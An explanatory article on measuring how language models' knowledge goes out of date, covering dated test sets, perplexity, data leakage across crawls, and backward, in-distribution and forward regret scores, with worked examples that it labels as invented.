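# Testing language models on earlier, current and later text to measure how their knowledge goes out of date

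## Why a language model's knowledge has a date

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The model learns facts from its training text, which ends at some date while the world keeps changing. In time-stratified evaluation, researchers score a model separately on test material from before, during and after the last period of its training text, to distinguish old knowledge the model has lost from new knowledge it never had.

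### From collected text to fixed parameters

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program gives the model a passage, and the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Nobody enters facts one by one, but the word after "Mark Carney, Governor of the Bank of" is easier to predict if the parameters somehow encode who Carney is, so the adjustments tend to store that information in them.

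Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, has been online since 2007 and releases roughly monthly batches called dumps. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) sorted 114 of these dumps, from May 2013 to July 2024, into a dated training set of 29 trillion tokens. Commercial developers add other sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed data, some user conversations, machine-generated text and physical texts the company acquired. Together they total more than 10 trillion tokens.

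A crawler can only save pages that exist on the day it visits, so each of these collections has a last day. Developers then need time to filter the text, train the model and test it, so a model is already somewhat out of date when it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the end of the training data and 1 September 2026 as the release date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The cutoff a developer publishes is called the declared cutoff. It is a simplification because the datasets behind one model end at different times, and tests may show that the model's knowledge runs out at a different date, called the effective cutoff.

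A model's parameters do not change after training. A user can tell the model some news, and the model can use it for the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same parameters. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, published a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. The passage concerns two other Claude models. Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. The prompt describes these events as later than the training-data cutoff, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice". Yet Anthropic's summary for the same model mentions some data collected as late as July 2026, so a few recent datasets evidently do not make a model up to date.

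The parameters change only when the developer trains again. The developer can start from scratch on a larger collection of text, or train an existing model further on newer text, which is called continual pretraining.

### Perplexity

The most direct test of a language model repeats the training task on text that the developers held back. Take the sentence "The Governor of the Bank of England is Andrew Bailey", and suppose that "Andrew" and "Bailey" are one token each. A model whose text ends in 2018 might give "Andrew" a probability of 0.02 and then, with "Andrew" in place, give "Bailey" 0.005. (These numbers are invented. They are not zero because Bailey was a known figure in British finance by then: according to the Bank of England's *Andrew Bailey* page, he had been a deputy governor and, from 2016, ran the Financial Conduct Authority.)

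Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token, where surprise means the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

The surprises for the two tokens here are 3.91 and 5.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 4.61. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 100, the same as for a uniform guess among 100 options. A model with newer text might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.96, for a log-perplexity of 0.28 and a perplexity of about 1.3. Lower is better for both measures.

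Real differences are far smaller, because a test averages over all the tokens in thousands of documents, and words like "of" and "said" are no harder to predict in 2019 than in 2017. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) compared two models of equal size on news articles from 2018 and 2019. The model trained on other text from those years reached a perplexity of 21.11, and the one whose training text stopped in 2017 reached 22.45. That is a gap of 0.06 in log-perplexity, or about 6% more perplexity, since small gaps in log-perplexity can be read roughly as percentages. A gap of that size could come from much worse predictions on a few names and almost no change elsewhere, which is why Li and colleagues also compute perplexity on proper nouns alone for some of their tests.

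### Closed-book questions

Researchers ask a model questions to test whether it would give a user the right name, because perplexity does not show this. In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question, with no search tool or supplied document, so any correct answer has to come from its parameters or from luck.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested models' knowledge of office-holders in this way. They trained models on news text ending in each year from 2012 to 2019, then trained each one further on questions about officials in 2011 to teach it the format. They then asked 438 questions about 2019, covering 22 government roles in 11 countries. Each question followed a template that included the role, the country, and the month or year. Accuracy fell substantially as the gap between the end of the training text and 2019 grew.

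The same researchers also gave models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, with the relevant article placed before each question. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. A year of missing training text makes no visible difference when the model can copy the answer from the page, so a test of how old a model's knowledge is has to be closed-book.

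### One office, three versions of a model

Mark Carney was Governor of the Bank of England from 1 July 2013 to 15 March 2020, according to the Bank's *Mark Carney* page. Andrew Bailey took over the next day, for a term that runs to March 2028. He was still Governor in October 2026, when Central Banking's *Little evidence of second-round inflation in UK* (2026) reported his views on inflation.

Suppose a developer trains a model on text up to the end of 2018, then trains it further on newer text to produce a 2021 version and later a 2025 version. Each version's year is its training date, the last period whose data it has trained on. Researchers have built model families like this. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), each year's model continues from the previous year's. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses web text in date order to produce year-end models,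 the latest from December 2024. The answers below are made up for illustration. The questions are closed-book, and "now" means late 2026.

| Training date | Who was Governor in 2014? | Who is Governor now? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Carney (right) | Carney (wrong) | 50% |
| 2021 | Carney (right) | Carney (wrong) | 50% |
| 2025 | Bailey (wrong) | Bailey (right) | 50% |

All three versions score 50%, and each fails for a different reason.

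The 2018 version fails because the fact arose after training. The Bank of England (2019) announced Bailey's appointment on 20 December 2019, so no text from 2018 could have contained it. "Carney" is a stale answer, meaning one that was once true but has since been replaced. *TiEBe* (2025), which tested models with questions about notable world events, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs, while most models also declined to answer more often. However, several of the models had cutoffs in late 2023 or mid-2024, so the last period mixes events they could not have learned about with events they could.

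The 2021 version gives the same two answers, even though its training text covers the handover and more than a year and a half of Bailey in office. One plausible cause is the quantity of older text, since nearly seven years of news had called Carney the Governor. Old pages also keep turning up in new crawls. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* that only 30–40% of the addresses in the 2024 and 2025 dumps they used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. Models also sometimes seem to store the right names but link them to the wrong offices. Lazaridou and colleagues noticed, though they offer it only as an anecdote, that their 2019 model mixed up the American and Russian presidents, who often appeared together in that year's news.

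The 2025 version has lost the old fact. The 2018 and 2021 versions answered "Carney" for 2014, but further training on text about Governor Bailey has overwritten that answer. Researchers call this forgetting. Li and colleagues saw something similar with the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. When they trained a model month after month on new web text only, its predictions of the documentation improved until 2016 and then got worse until 2024.

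The diagnosis depends on the 2025 version being a descendant of the other two. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific and technological text, has a separate model, trained from scratch, for each year from 2013 to 2025. If its 2025 model failed on something its 2018 model got right, the failure would not be forgetting, because the 2025 model never had the 2018 model's parameters.

A correct answer doesn't always show that a model knows when a fact was true. The 2018 version may associate only one name with the office of Governor of the Bank of England, and would then answer "Carney" for 2014, 2019 and 1950. A model can also learn about a change before it happens. Text from the last days of 2019 names Bailey as the next Governor, but Carney was still Governor in January 2020. Anyone writing such questions has to know both when a fact took effect and when it was first published.

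The merging in the last column of the table also happens with real models. Öncel and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B further on newer web text and compared its answers to true-or-false questions about earlier news. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, even though 8.2% of the answers went from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be due to guessing, since random guesses on true-or-false questions are right half the time, but overall accuracy would have looked almost the same if no answers had changed.

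### Three scores by period

Time-stratified evaluation replaces the single figure with three. For the 2021 version, questions about 2014 count towards backward performance, the score on test periods earlier than the training date. Questions about 2021 count towards in-distribution performance, the score on the period that matches the training date. Questions about 2022 or later count towards forward performance.

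These scores group questions by period, while the three situations group errors by cause, so the categories do not match exactly. For example, "Who is Governor in 2026?" is a forward question for all three versions, but only the 2018 version lacked the text to answer it, because the last change of Governor was in 2020. A poor backward score may mean that the model lost the old facts or that it never had them, and telling which requires asking an earlier version the same questions. A poor in-distribution score is easier to interpret because the relevant text was in the newest training data, so the model failed to learn it.

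### Why the cause matters

The usual remedy for a model that has lost old facts is replay, which means mixing older text into each update. Li and colleagues found replay essential for maintaining performance on older web pages. But it would not help the 2018 version, which needs newer text because text from before 2019 doesn't mention Governor Bailey.

The 2021 version already had the newer text, and it probably needs more exposure to it, or cleaner text with fewer outdated pages. Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing the same text again helps. Öncel and colleagues trained six models on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs, and five also got better at questions about events *before* their cutoffs. The researchers attribute this mainly to old pages that the crawler had collected again. That seems likely, but they did not isolate the effect.

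Supplying the answer through a search tool or a notice in the prompt works in all three cases and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It helps only when the lookup takes place, and a model that readily produces "Carney" may not look the answer up.

A developer who sees only the 50% cannot tell which of these repairs to use, and the wrong one can make the model worse. For example, training the 2025 version on more new text without mixing in older text would repeat the procedure that made it lose the 2014 answer.

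## How dated test sets are built

To compute backward, in-distribution and forward performance, researchers need test items from many periods. They choose a source that has produced text for years, date every item, keep the items out of the training text, and try to keep the periods otherwise similar. TiC-LM, an unusually large benchmark built by Li and colleagues at Apple and the University of Washington, tests models on pages from 114 monthly Common Crawl dumps, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and the manuals of two programming libraries.

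### Dating a page

A page has a date when it was written, a date when a crawler saved it, and dates when the facts on it became public. Confusing these dates can distort any of the three scores.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 20 December 2019 about Andrew Bailey's appointment, and a crawler saves the page again in May 2021. A researcher who goes by the crawl date files the article under May 2021. A model whose training text ends in December 2020 has probably seen the article already and predicts it well, but the result is counted as performance on text from after the model's training period. With enough such pages, the model appears to go out of date more slowly than it does.

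Dating a page by its printed date causes the opposite error if someone has edited the page since. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes a search restricted to pages from before November 2021 that returned a missile database, which first appeared in 2017 but had entries up to 2023. Another search returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows an article dated January 2024 that contains news of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. If a test set files the missile database under 2017, a model trained on text up to 2018 cannot predict the newer entries. Its backward score then falls, which looks like forgetting even though the model never saw those entries.

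Scans of old books can also include text that modern libraries added. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), researchers had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes from the scans.

The date a fact became public can also differ from the date of the events it describes. The US Federal Reserve publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings about three weeks after each meeting. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) therefore dates the minutes by their release. Its raw data still included 28 files dated 3 to 66 days before publication. A model whose training text ended in that gap could not have read the minutes, but a test using the earlier date would count its failure as poor in-distribution performance. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a set of monthly financial questions, applies the same rule to statistics, so economic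 data for September first released in October belongs to October. Where possible, it also takes each figure from the version of the database that existed at the time, because agencies revise their numbers later.

The crawl date is still the right one to use for some purposes. TiC-LM labels its Common Crawl pages by the month the dump came out, for both training and testing. A good score on May 2021 then means the model predicts text like that month's crawl, but not necessarily that it knows that month's news.

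### Old pages in new crawls

The difference matters because a new dump contains a lot of old text. Öncel and colleagues report that 30–40% of addresses are new, but this only roughly indicates how much of the text is old, because an address can be older or newer than its text. A newspaper's front page changes daily at the same address, while a new address may hold a copy of a ten-year-old article.

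How often a crawler saves the same page also depends on the source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles from Common Crawl. Keeping only the latest copy from each web address cut the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, so each address had appeared almost four times on average. The same step cut the part in other languages only from 39 million to 37 million.

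*Dated Data* (2024) measured the age of the training text itself by searching datasets for pages resembling Wikipedia articles and matching each one to the closest monthly version of the article. A Common Crawl dump from 2023 contained versions going back to 2016. In the open training dataset RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, although the dataset also included a complete Wikipedia snapshot from that year. Some old versions come from websites that copy Wikipedia, which is why a dataset that excluded wikipedia.org still contained its articles. Few sources are copied as much as Wikipedia, so the 80% figure probably does not apply to the web as a whole.

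Ordinary crawled pages mix old and new text, so a forward score averaged over them understates how much the model is missing about recent events. The lag can affect the other scores too. Li and colleagues found that the models that did best on a given month of Wikipedia were often those trained on Common Crawl dumps from years later, and they suggest that the copies of Wikipedia in Common Crawl may be older than the live site.

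### Filtering without hindsight

Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, which developers filter out before training. In a dated collection, the filter can bring in knowledge from later years even if every page has the right date, because later events can influence which pages are kept. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from web search. A search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, returned material that probably would not have ranked highly before the date became associated with the war between Israel and Hamas.

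Li and colleagues therefore process each month without using anything from later months. They apply simple rules to one page at a time, such as keeping only English text. They skip the last step of the recipe they started from, a classifier that selects high-quality pages, because its training examples came from all months and included text generated by GPT-4.

Duplicates are harder to deal with. *RedPajama* (2024) describes removing them from the dataset's second version by starting with the newest dump and working backwards, so what remains of an old month depends on what the crawler found years afterwards. Working forwards avoids this, but it can delete text that a dated test needs, because a page on which only the Governor's name has changed looks like a copy of its earlier version. *TiC-LM* removes near-identical pages and lines only within each month. It also tested working forwards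 in ten-month windows, and models trained on the result did slightly better on Wikipedia and worse on both programming manuals.

### Keeping test pages out of training

The pages in TiC-LM come in ten random portions. The researchers trained on one portion and took test pages from another, up to 16.7 million tokens for each month. They did not remove duplicates across portions or months, so a test page can also appear in the training data. To see whether this mattered, they deleted test text that also appeared in the corresponding training set and scored the models again. The new scores correlated strongly with the old ones.

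That makes it unlikely that copied pages determine which training method looks best. It is weaker evidence about the size of the forward scores, because the check seems to cover only training pages from the same month as the test pages, so earlier copies of a re-crawled page could remain in the training data.

Researchers can also use dates to keep test items out of the training text. Öncel and colleagues wrote one set of questions from pages published after their last training dump, so the training text could not include those pages. This method works only for measuring forward performance, because a test of old knowledge has to draw on a period that the training text covers.

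### Changed and unchanged facts on Wikipedia

Most of the text in a monthly snapshot of Wikipedia was written before that month. The yearly snapshots behind *Time Machine GPT* (2024) include articles that nobody had edited for some time. This makes sense for training, because a reader at the end of the year would have found those same versions. To test new knowledge, researchers have to isolate what changed between two snapshots.

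Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *TemporalWiki*, compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from August to December 2021. Each comparison produced roughly 350 million tokens of new or edited text from about 300,000 articles, out of 4.6 billion tokens in the whole encyclopedia. The test items come from Wikidata, a sister project that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). A fact counts as unchanged if both snapshots contain it, and as changed if the later snapshot has a new relation or object for the subject.

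The researchers kept an apparent change only if the subject's article was among that month's edited articles and the text mentioned the object. They then dropped objects longer than five words and limited how often any one subject, relation or object could appear. For August to September 2021, these filters left 1,776 of the 1,209,272 apparent changes.

Not all "changed" facts reflect changes in the world, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. An editor can add a fact that has been true for decades, and an older model may already get it right. Good performance on these facts therefore does not always show new learning.

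TiC-LM extends the method to the years 2014 to 2024. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, keeps only the last four months of snapshots, so Li and colleagues took older ones from the Internet Archive. Some months are missing there. Their test has 61 monthly sets, each with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages. The comparison ignores capitalization and punctuation so that minor tidying does not count as a change. They do not match passages to Wikidata, because it covers Wikipedia incompletely and the dates of the two sometimes differ.

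Both teams compute perplexity only on proper nouns, because averaging over every token would obscure the few names that take factual knowledge to predict. But proper nouns are an imperfect proxy for facts. For example, a score based on them misses the new number in an edit shown in *TemporalWiki*, which raised the branch count in the article on LifeBank, a Philippine lender, from 520 to 536.

Questions would be closer to what users need. Li and colleagues wrote some that asked models to complete sentences such as "Douglas Adams' most notable work is", but their models, which had up to 3 billion parameters, got so few right that noise hid any trend over time.

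### Accepted answers and software manuals

On Stack Exchange, a person who asks a question can mark one of the replies as accepted. TiC-LM uses accepted answers from 2008 to 2024 and reports results for three sites, on programming, mathematics and English usage. It sorts questions by the date of their accepted answers. If a site had fewer than 500 questions in a month, the researchers merged neighbouring months until the period had at least that many.

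The model receives the title and text of the question, and only the tokens of the answer count towards its perplexity. In real use, the user writes the question, so how well the model predicts its wording matters little. Scoring proper nouns would work poorly here because code, symbols and ordinary words carry most of the content. However, answer perplexity favours the wording of the answer the asker accepted and gives no credit to an equally good answer worded differently.

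Edits can also make the dates of Stack Exchange posts unreliable. The public archive includes the latest text of each post and, in a separate file, its history. A test that pairs the latest text with the original date may contain corrections made years later.

Software manuals have much clearer dates. Li and colleagues restored a library's code to its state at each official release and generated the manual from it. They did this for 16 releases of NumPy, from June 2017 to August 2024, and 11 of PyTorch, a newer library for building neural networks, from March 2021 to July 2024.

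### Keeping the mix constant

PyTorch's manual had 1,373 documents in March 2021, 2,998 in June and 4,385 by July 2024. If a model predicts the June version less well than the March version, the cause may be newer features or a different collection of pages. NumPy's manual grew far less, from 2,072 documents to 2,528 over seven years.

Web crawls shift in the same way. The share of Wikipedia and news pages in TiC-LM's dumps dropped sharply in 2017. *RedPajama* reports unusually few unique documents in the crawls from 2014 to 2017 and suggests that Common Crawl was using a different list of starting addresses. Whether or not the two are connected, a change in a crawler's settings can alter perplexity from one month to the next without any change in the world. Scoring Wikipedia and news separately, as TiC-LM also does, removes part of this effect.

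The simplest way to make test sets more comparable across periods is to fix the number of questions from each source. FinCutBench has 200 questions for every month: 100 from market data, 70 from research reports and 30 from economic indicators. Quotas cannot make the questions equally difficult every month, so TiC-LM also compares each score with that of a reference model trained on data from all periods.

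### Questions from news and facts from records

News is a convenient source of questions because the date of an article also dates the question, and many of the events are new. Daily Oracle, which Öncel and colleagues used for their tests, consists of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions made from each day's news.

However, the answers to such questions often stay the same. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) gives the example of how much Elon Musk's deal for Twitter was worth. A model trained before the deal lacks the answer, but there was no earlier answer for it to learn. To detect outdated answers, researchers need questions whose correct answers changed over time. The 2023 study used a set with separate answers for 2018 and 2021.

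Dated records make it easier to write questions about facts that have changed, since a list of office-holders or a Wikidata entry can show both the old value and the new one. But records often produce awkward text. *TemporalWiki* joins subject, relation and object, which can leave out the verb, and a model may give the resulting string a low probability for reasons unrelated to the fact. *Carpe Diem* (2023) combines the two approaches by building questions automatically from changes between monthly Wikipedia snapshots from February to August 2023. Li and colleagues avoided using language models to write test items because a model could introduce its own biases.

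Another weakness of questions with two possible answers, whatever their source, is that a model can score above 0.5, the expected result of guessing, even if its training text ends before the events in question. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. A model whose text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. The researchers attribute scores like this to the model's expectations about different dates and eras, though with only 52 quarters, luck may also have played a part. The score of such a model on the same questions is therefore a better baseline than an assumed 0.5.

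### How a test ages

A question about 2021 measures forward performance in a model trained up to 2019 and backward performance in one trained up to 2024. *TemporalWiki* first measured forward performance, but it measures backward performance in newer models. In the original experiments, the starting model had been trained on Wikipedia as of August 2021. Its perplexity was 452 on facts that changed between November and December 2021 and 357 on facts that stayed the same, so the changed facts were a plausible test of new knowledge.

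*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) used the same facts to test a method that schedules when a model should see old training examples again. Its model, Llama 3.2 3B, has a declared cutoff of December 2023, two years after the last snapshot, so both groups of facts predate the cutoff. Before any further training, the model had lower perplexity on the changed facts (1,961) than on the others (2,263). The researchers therefore treat the test only as a check on whether the model retains what it knew. Perplexities from the two studies are not comparable because the models split text into tokens differently.

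Atreya and colleagues had to build their own sets to test new knowledge. For Llama, they compared Wikipedia in November 2023 with Wikipedia in January 2024, so some of the "new" edits may be older than the cutoff. Their new code comes from repositories created after July 2024, but some of it may be older than that because programmers often copy older code into new projects.

Answer keys also go out of date. In a 2018 test, the correct answer to "Who is the Governor of the Bank of England?" is Carney, so a current model loses a point for answering Bailey. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated keys in several established tests marked correct answers as wrong, and that this tended to happen more often to newer models. Putting the date into the question, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, keeps the answer valid, but the question still gets older, so anyone who wants to measure forward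 performance has to keep adding recent items. Jang and colleagues published their code so that others could build a new set from each month's snapshots.

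## The three scores and how to compute them

A researcher tests every version of a model on every test period and puts the results in a matrix, with a row for each training date and a column for each test period. The entry E(i, j) is the log-perplexity of the version with training date i on the test items from period j. For their general web test, Li and colleagues scored 12 versions (from the first month of each year from 2014 to 2024, and from July 2024) on all 114 months, which gives 1,368 scores for each training method. Backward, in-distribution and forward performance are averages over different parts of this matrix.

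The grid also works with accuracy, which many older studies use, but accuracy changes only when a model's top answer changes. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) argues that forgetting is gradual and that accuracy misses much of it, and proposes six measures based on a classifier's output probabilities. For example, if an update lowers the probability of "Carney" as the Governor in 2014 from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still right, but the surprise rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

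The order of averaging affects perplexity scores. On web pages, Li and colleagues average the surprise over all tokens in a month. On Stack Exchange, they compute a perplexity for each accepted answer and then average the perplexities, so a few badly predicted answers can dominate a month's score. For example, if a model has a perplexity of 5 on one answer and 500 on another, the average is 252.5, whose logarithm is 5.5. Averaging the two log-perplexities instead gives 3.9.

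### Regret

Suppose a version has a log-perplexity of 2.60 on text from 2016 and 2.70 on text from 2020. The 2020 score may be worse only because the 2020 text is harder to predict.

The reference model that Li and colleagues use to correct for this has as many parameters as the model under test, but they trained it from scratch on all months up to July 2024. If E*(j) is the reference model's log-perplexity on period j, then regret is

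R(i, j) = E(i, j) − E*(j)

If the reference model scores 2.50 on 2016 text and 2.65 on 2020 text, the version's regrets are 0.10 and 0.05, so it is further behind the reference model on the 2016 text.

Regret can be negative, because the reference model divides its training among all months and a version just trained on one month may predict that month better. Regret also depends on the amount of training. Li and colleagues' reference model was trained on 220 billion tokens, but some of the models they compared with it were trained on 440 billion, so part of those models' low regret probably comes from the extra training rather than dates.

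Subtracting the reference score matters when comparing scores within one method's grid. Without it, a forward score could be worse than a backward score just because recent text is harder to predict. The subtraction never changes which of two methods has the better average, since it lowers both methods' entries in a column by the same amount.

### The three averages

If the same T periods serve as training dates and test periods, the grid is square, and the scores are:

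- **In-distribution performance:** the average of the T entries on the diagonal, R(1, 1), R(2, 2) and so on to R(T, T).
- **Backward performance:** the average of the T(T − 1)/2 entries where j comes before i. They lie below the diagonal.
- **Forward performance:** the average of the T(T − 1)/2 entries where j comes after i. They lie above the diagonal.

Lower is better for all three, because they are averages of regret.

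Software manuals and model updates come out on different dates, so the manuals' grids have no natural diagonal. For each model version, Li and colleagues find the latest test period on or before its training date and count that pair as in-distribution. If several versions share the same latest test period, only the one trained closest to it counts as in-distribution. Every other pair counts as backward if the test period is earlier than the training date, and as forward if it is later.

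Suppose a library releases manuals in June 2020 and March 2022, and a developer updates a model every January:

| Training date | Manual of June 2020 | Manual of March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | forward | forward |
| January 2021 | in-distribution | forward |
| January 2022 | backward | forward |
| January 2023 | backward | in-distribution |

The June 2020 release is the latest one for both the January 2021 and January 2022 versions, and the 2021 version is closer to it. The second manual came out two months after the January 2022 version, so that pair counts as forward. The January 2023 version gets the in-distribution entry for the second manual, even though the manual was ten months old by then. "In-distribution" is therefore a looser description here than it is for monthly web pages.

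The rule can also produce very uneven numbers of entries. In the PyTorch test, 8 of the 12 model versions predate all 11 manuals and account for 88 of the 132 entries, all of them forward. Some of these versions predate PyTorch's first release in 2016, so the forward score partly measures how well a model predicts the manual of a library it has never encountered.

### A worked example with four periods

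Suppose three developers each train a model on text from period 1. The first then trains its model further on each new period's text alone. The second also replays older text in every update. The third never updates its model, so its four rows are identical. The regrets below are invented.

| Method | Date | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 1 | .02 | .10 | .16 | .20 |
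| | 2 | .06 | .01 | .09 | .15 |
| | 3 | .10 | .05 | .00 | .08 |
| | 4 | .14 | .09 | .05 | −.01 |
| With replay | 1 | .02 | .10 | .16 | .20 |
| | 2 | .02 | .03 | .10 | .16 |
| | 3 | .02 | .02 | .03 | .10 |
| | 4 | .02 | .02 | .02 | .02 |
| Never updated | 1 to 4 | .02 | .10 | .16 | .20 |

For the model trained on new data only, the diagonal entries are .02, .01, .00 and −.01, which average .005. The six backward entries are .06, .10, .05, .14, .09 and .05. They add up to .49, so their average, the backward score, is .082. The last column of the next table shows change since learning, which is explained below.

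| Method | In-distribution | Backward | Forward | Change since learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | .005 | .082 | .130 | .068 |
| With replay | .025 | .020 | .137 | −.005 |
| Never updated | .120 | .070 | .170 | 0 |

Training on new data alone gives the best in-distribution score and the worst backward score. Replay makes the model slightly worse on the newest text and much better on older text.

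The model that was never updated has a backward score of .070, nearly as bad as the .082 of the model that forgets, even though its parameters have not changed and it has forgotten nothing. Its score is this high because three of its six backward entries concern periods 2 and 3, which are in the past by the time the developer runs the test, but the model was never trained on text from them. Its regrets on those entries are .10, .10 and .16, compared with .02 on each of the three entries for period 1.

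To separate lost knowledge from knowledge the model never had, a researcher can compare each backward entry with the score on the same period when that period was new:

change since learning = R(i, j) − R(j, j), averaged over the backward entries

For the first method, regret on period 1 rises from .02 to .06, .10 and .14, which are increases of .04, .08 and .12. Regret on period 2 rises from .01 to .05 and .09, and on period 3 from .00 to .05. The six increases average .068. The average is −.005 for the model with replay, a slight improvement, and exactly 0 for the model that was never updated.

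This calculation doesn't need a reference model. Both terms contain E*(j), which cancels, and what remains is E(i, j) − E(j, j).

### Where the definitions come from

Change since learning is close to the original meaning of "backward transfer". In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) used a grid of accuracies to record how well models perform as they learn a series of tasks. They defined backward transfer as the final accuracy on each earlier task (the last row) minus the accuracy right after the model learned that task (the diagonal), averaged over those tasks. A negative number means forgetting, since higher accuracy is better. Applied to the regrets above, where a positive number means forgetting, the formula gives .083 for new data only, −.007 with replay and 0 without updates.

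Their forward transfer is the accuracy on the next task before training on it, minus the accuracy of a model with random parameters. That baseline is of little use for dated language tests. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would guess almost uniformly and have a log-perplexity of about 10.8. Every trained model would beat it by so much that a difference of 0.1 between two of them would be hard to notice.

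Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also reported the average final accuracy, and advised using the transfer scores to choose between models with similar averages. The average has to come first because a model can avoid forgetting without being accurate. In one of their experiments, on 20 sets of handwritten digits rotated by different angles, they trained a separate small network for each set. Training on later sets could not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was 0.00, but average accuracy was only 0.56. A single larger network trained with their own method reached an average accuracy of 0.86.

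*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) extended backward transfer to every version, so that forgetting halfway through the series also counts. The last column of the table uses this formula with the sign reversed. The paper also changed forward transfer to a plain average of the entries above the diagonal and dropped the random baseline. Without that baseline, correct guesses can look like transfer on tests with few possible answers. In the paper's own experiment, which added image classes ten at a time, all five methods had a forward transfer of exactly 0.1000. Guessing among ten classes would give the same score, so there was probably no transfer at all.

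*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) measures forgetting from the best earlier score instead of the score right after learning. This matters when a model keeps improving on a period after first learning it, as in Li and colleagues' Wikipedia tests. Suppose regret on a period is .05 when the period is new, falls to .01 after two updates and then climbs back to .05. The change since learning is 0, but regret is .04 higher than at its best.

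The same work defines "intransigence", a model's inability to learn new tasks. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), a survey of methods for adding new classes to a classifier, describes it as the gap in performance on new tasks between the model and one trained on all the data together. In-distribution regret is nearly the same measure. In the survey's comparison, further training with no protection for old knowledge had the least intransigence, much as training on new data alone gives the best scores on the diagonal in the example.

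Another problem with forgetting scores for classifiers, as *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) points out, is that the task gets harder as training adds classes. A program that has to tell 100 kinds of object apart will make more mistakes than one that has to tell 10 apart, even if it remembers the first 10 perfectly. Language models mostly avoid this problem, at least in tests like TiC-LM, where they choose from the same vocabulary of tokens throughout.

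*The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applied plain averages to dated data. It sorted photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014 into periods and took separate averages of accuracy on the diagonal, below it and above it. It kept the name backward transfer for the average below the diagonal and forward transfer for the one above, although neither measures a change any more. Each name can therefore refer to two quantities, which can rank models differently.

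In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used another measure, which they call temporal generalization. They trained a model on tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020 in turn, then trained it on examples of a task, such as predicting hashtags, from an earlier year and tested it on examples from 2020. This is similar to forward performance, except that the model has already read text from 2020 and only the task examples it trained on are old.

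### The trouble with a poor starting score

Li and colleagues decided against using change since learning as the backward score, although it identifies the model that forgets, because a poor E(j, j) can make later scores look misleadingly good. For example, a model might learn each new period badly, with a regret of .15, and improve to .10 after later updates. Its change since learning would be −.05, much better than the −.005 of the model with replay, even though its regret on old text would be .10 and the replay model's is .02.

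The same problem arises with programs that find anomalies in images. A program may forget little and still perform much worse than a jointly trained model, so *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), a benchmark for these programs, reports both forgetting and the performance gap to a jointly trained model.

Results from *TIC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to match images with captions, show how much the choice of baseline matters. The grid below covers one of the datasets, made up of Flickr photographs divided into four periods. The developers continued training the same model in each period and replayed all the older data. Each entry is the percentage of searches that ranked the right match first.

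| Training date | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 56.9 | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 42.5 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 74.6 | 75.3 |

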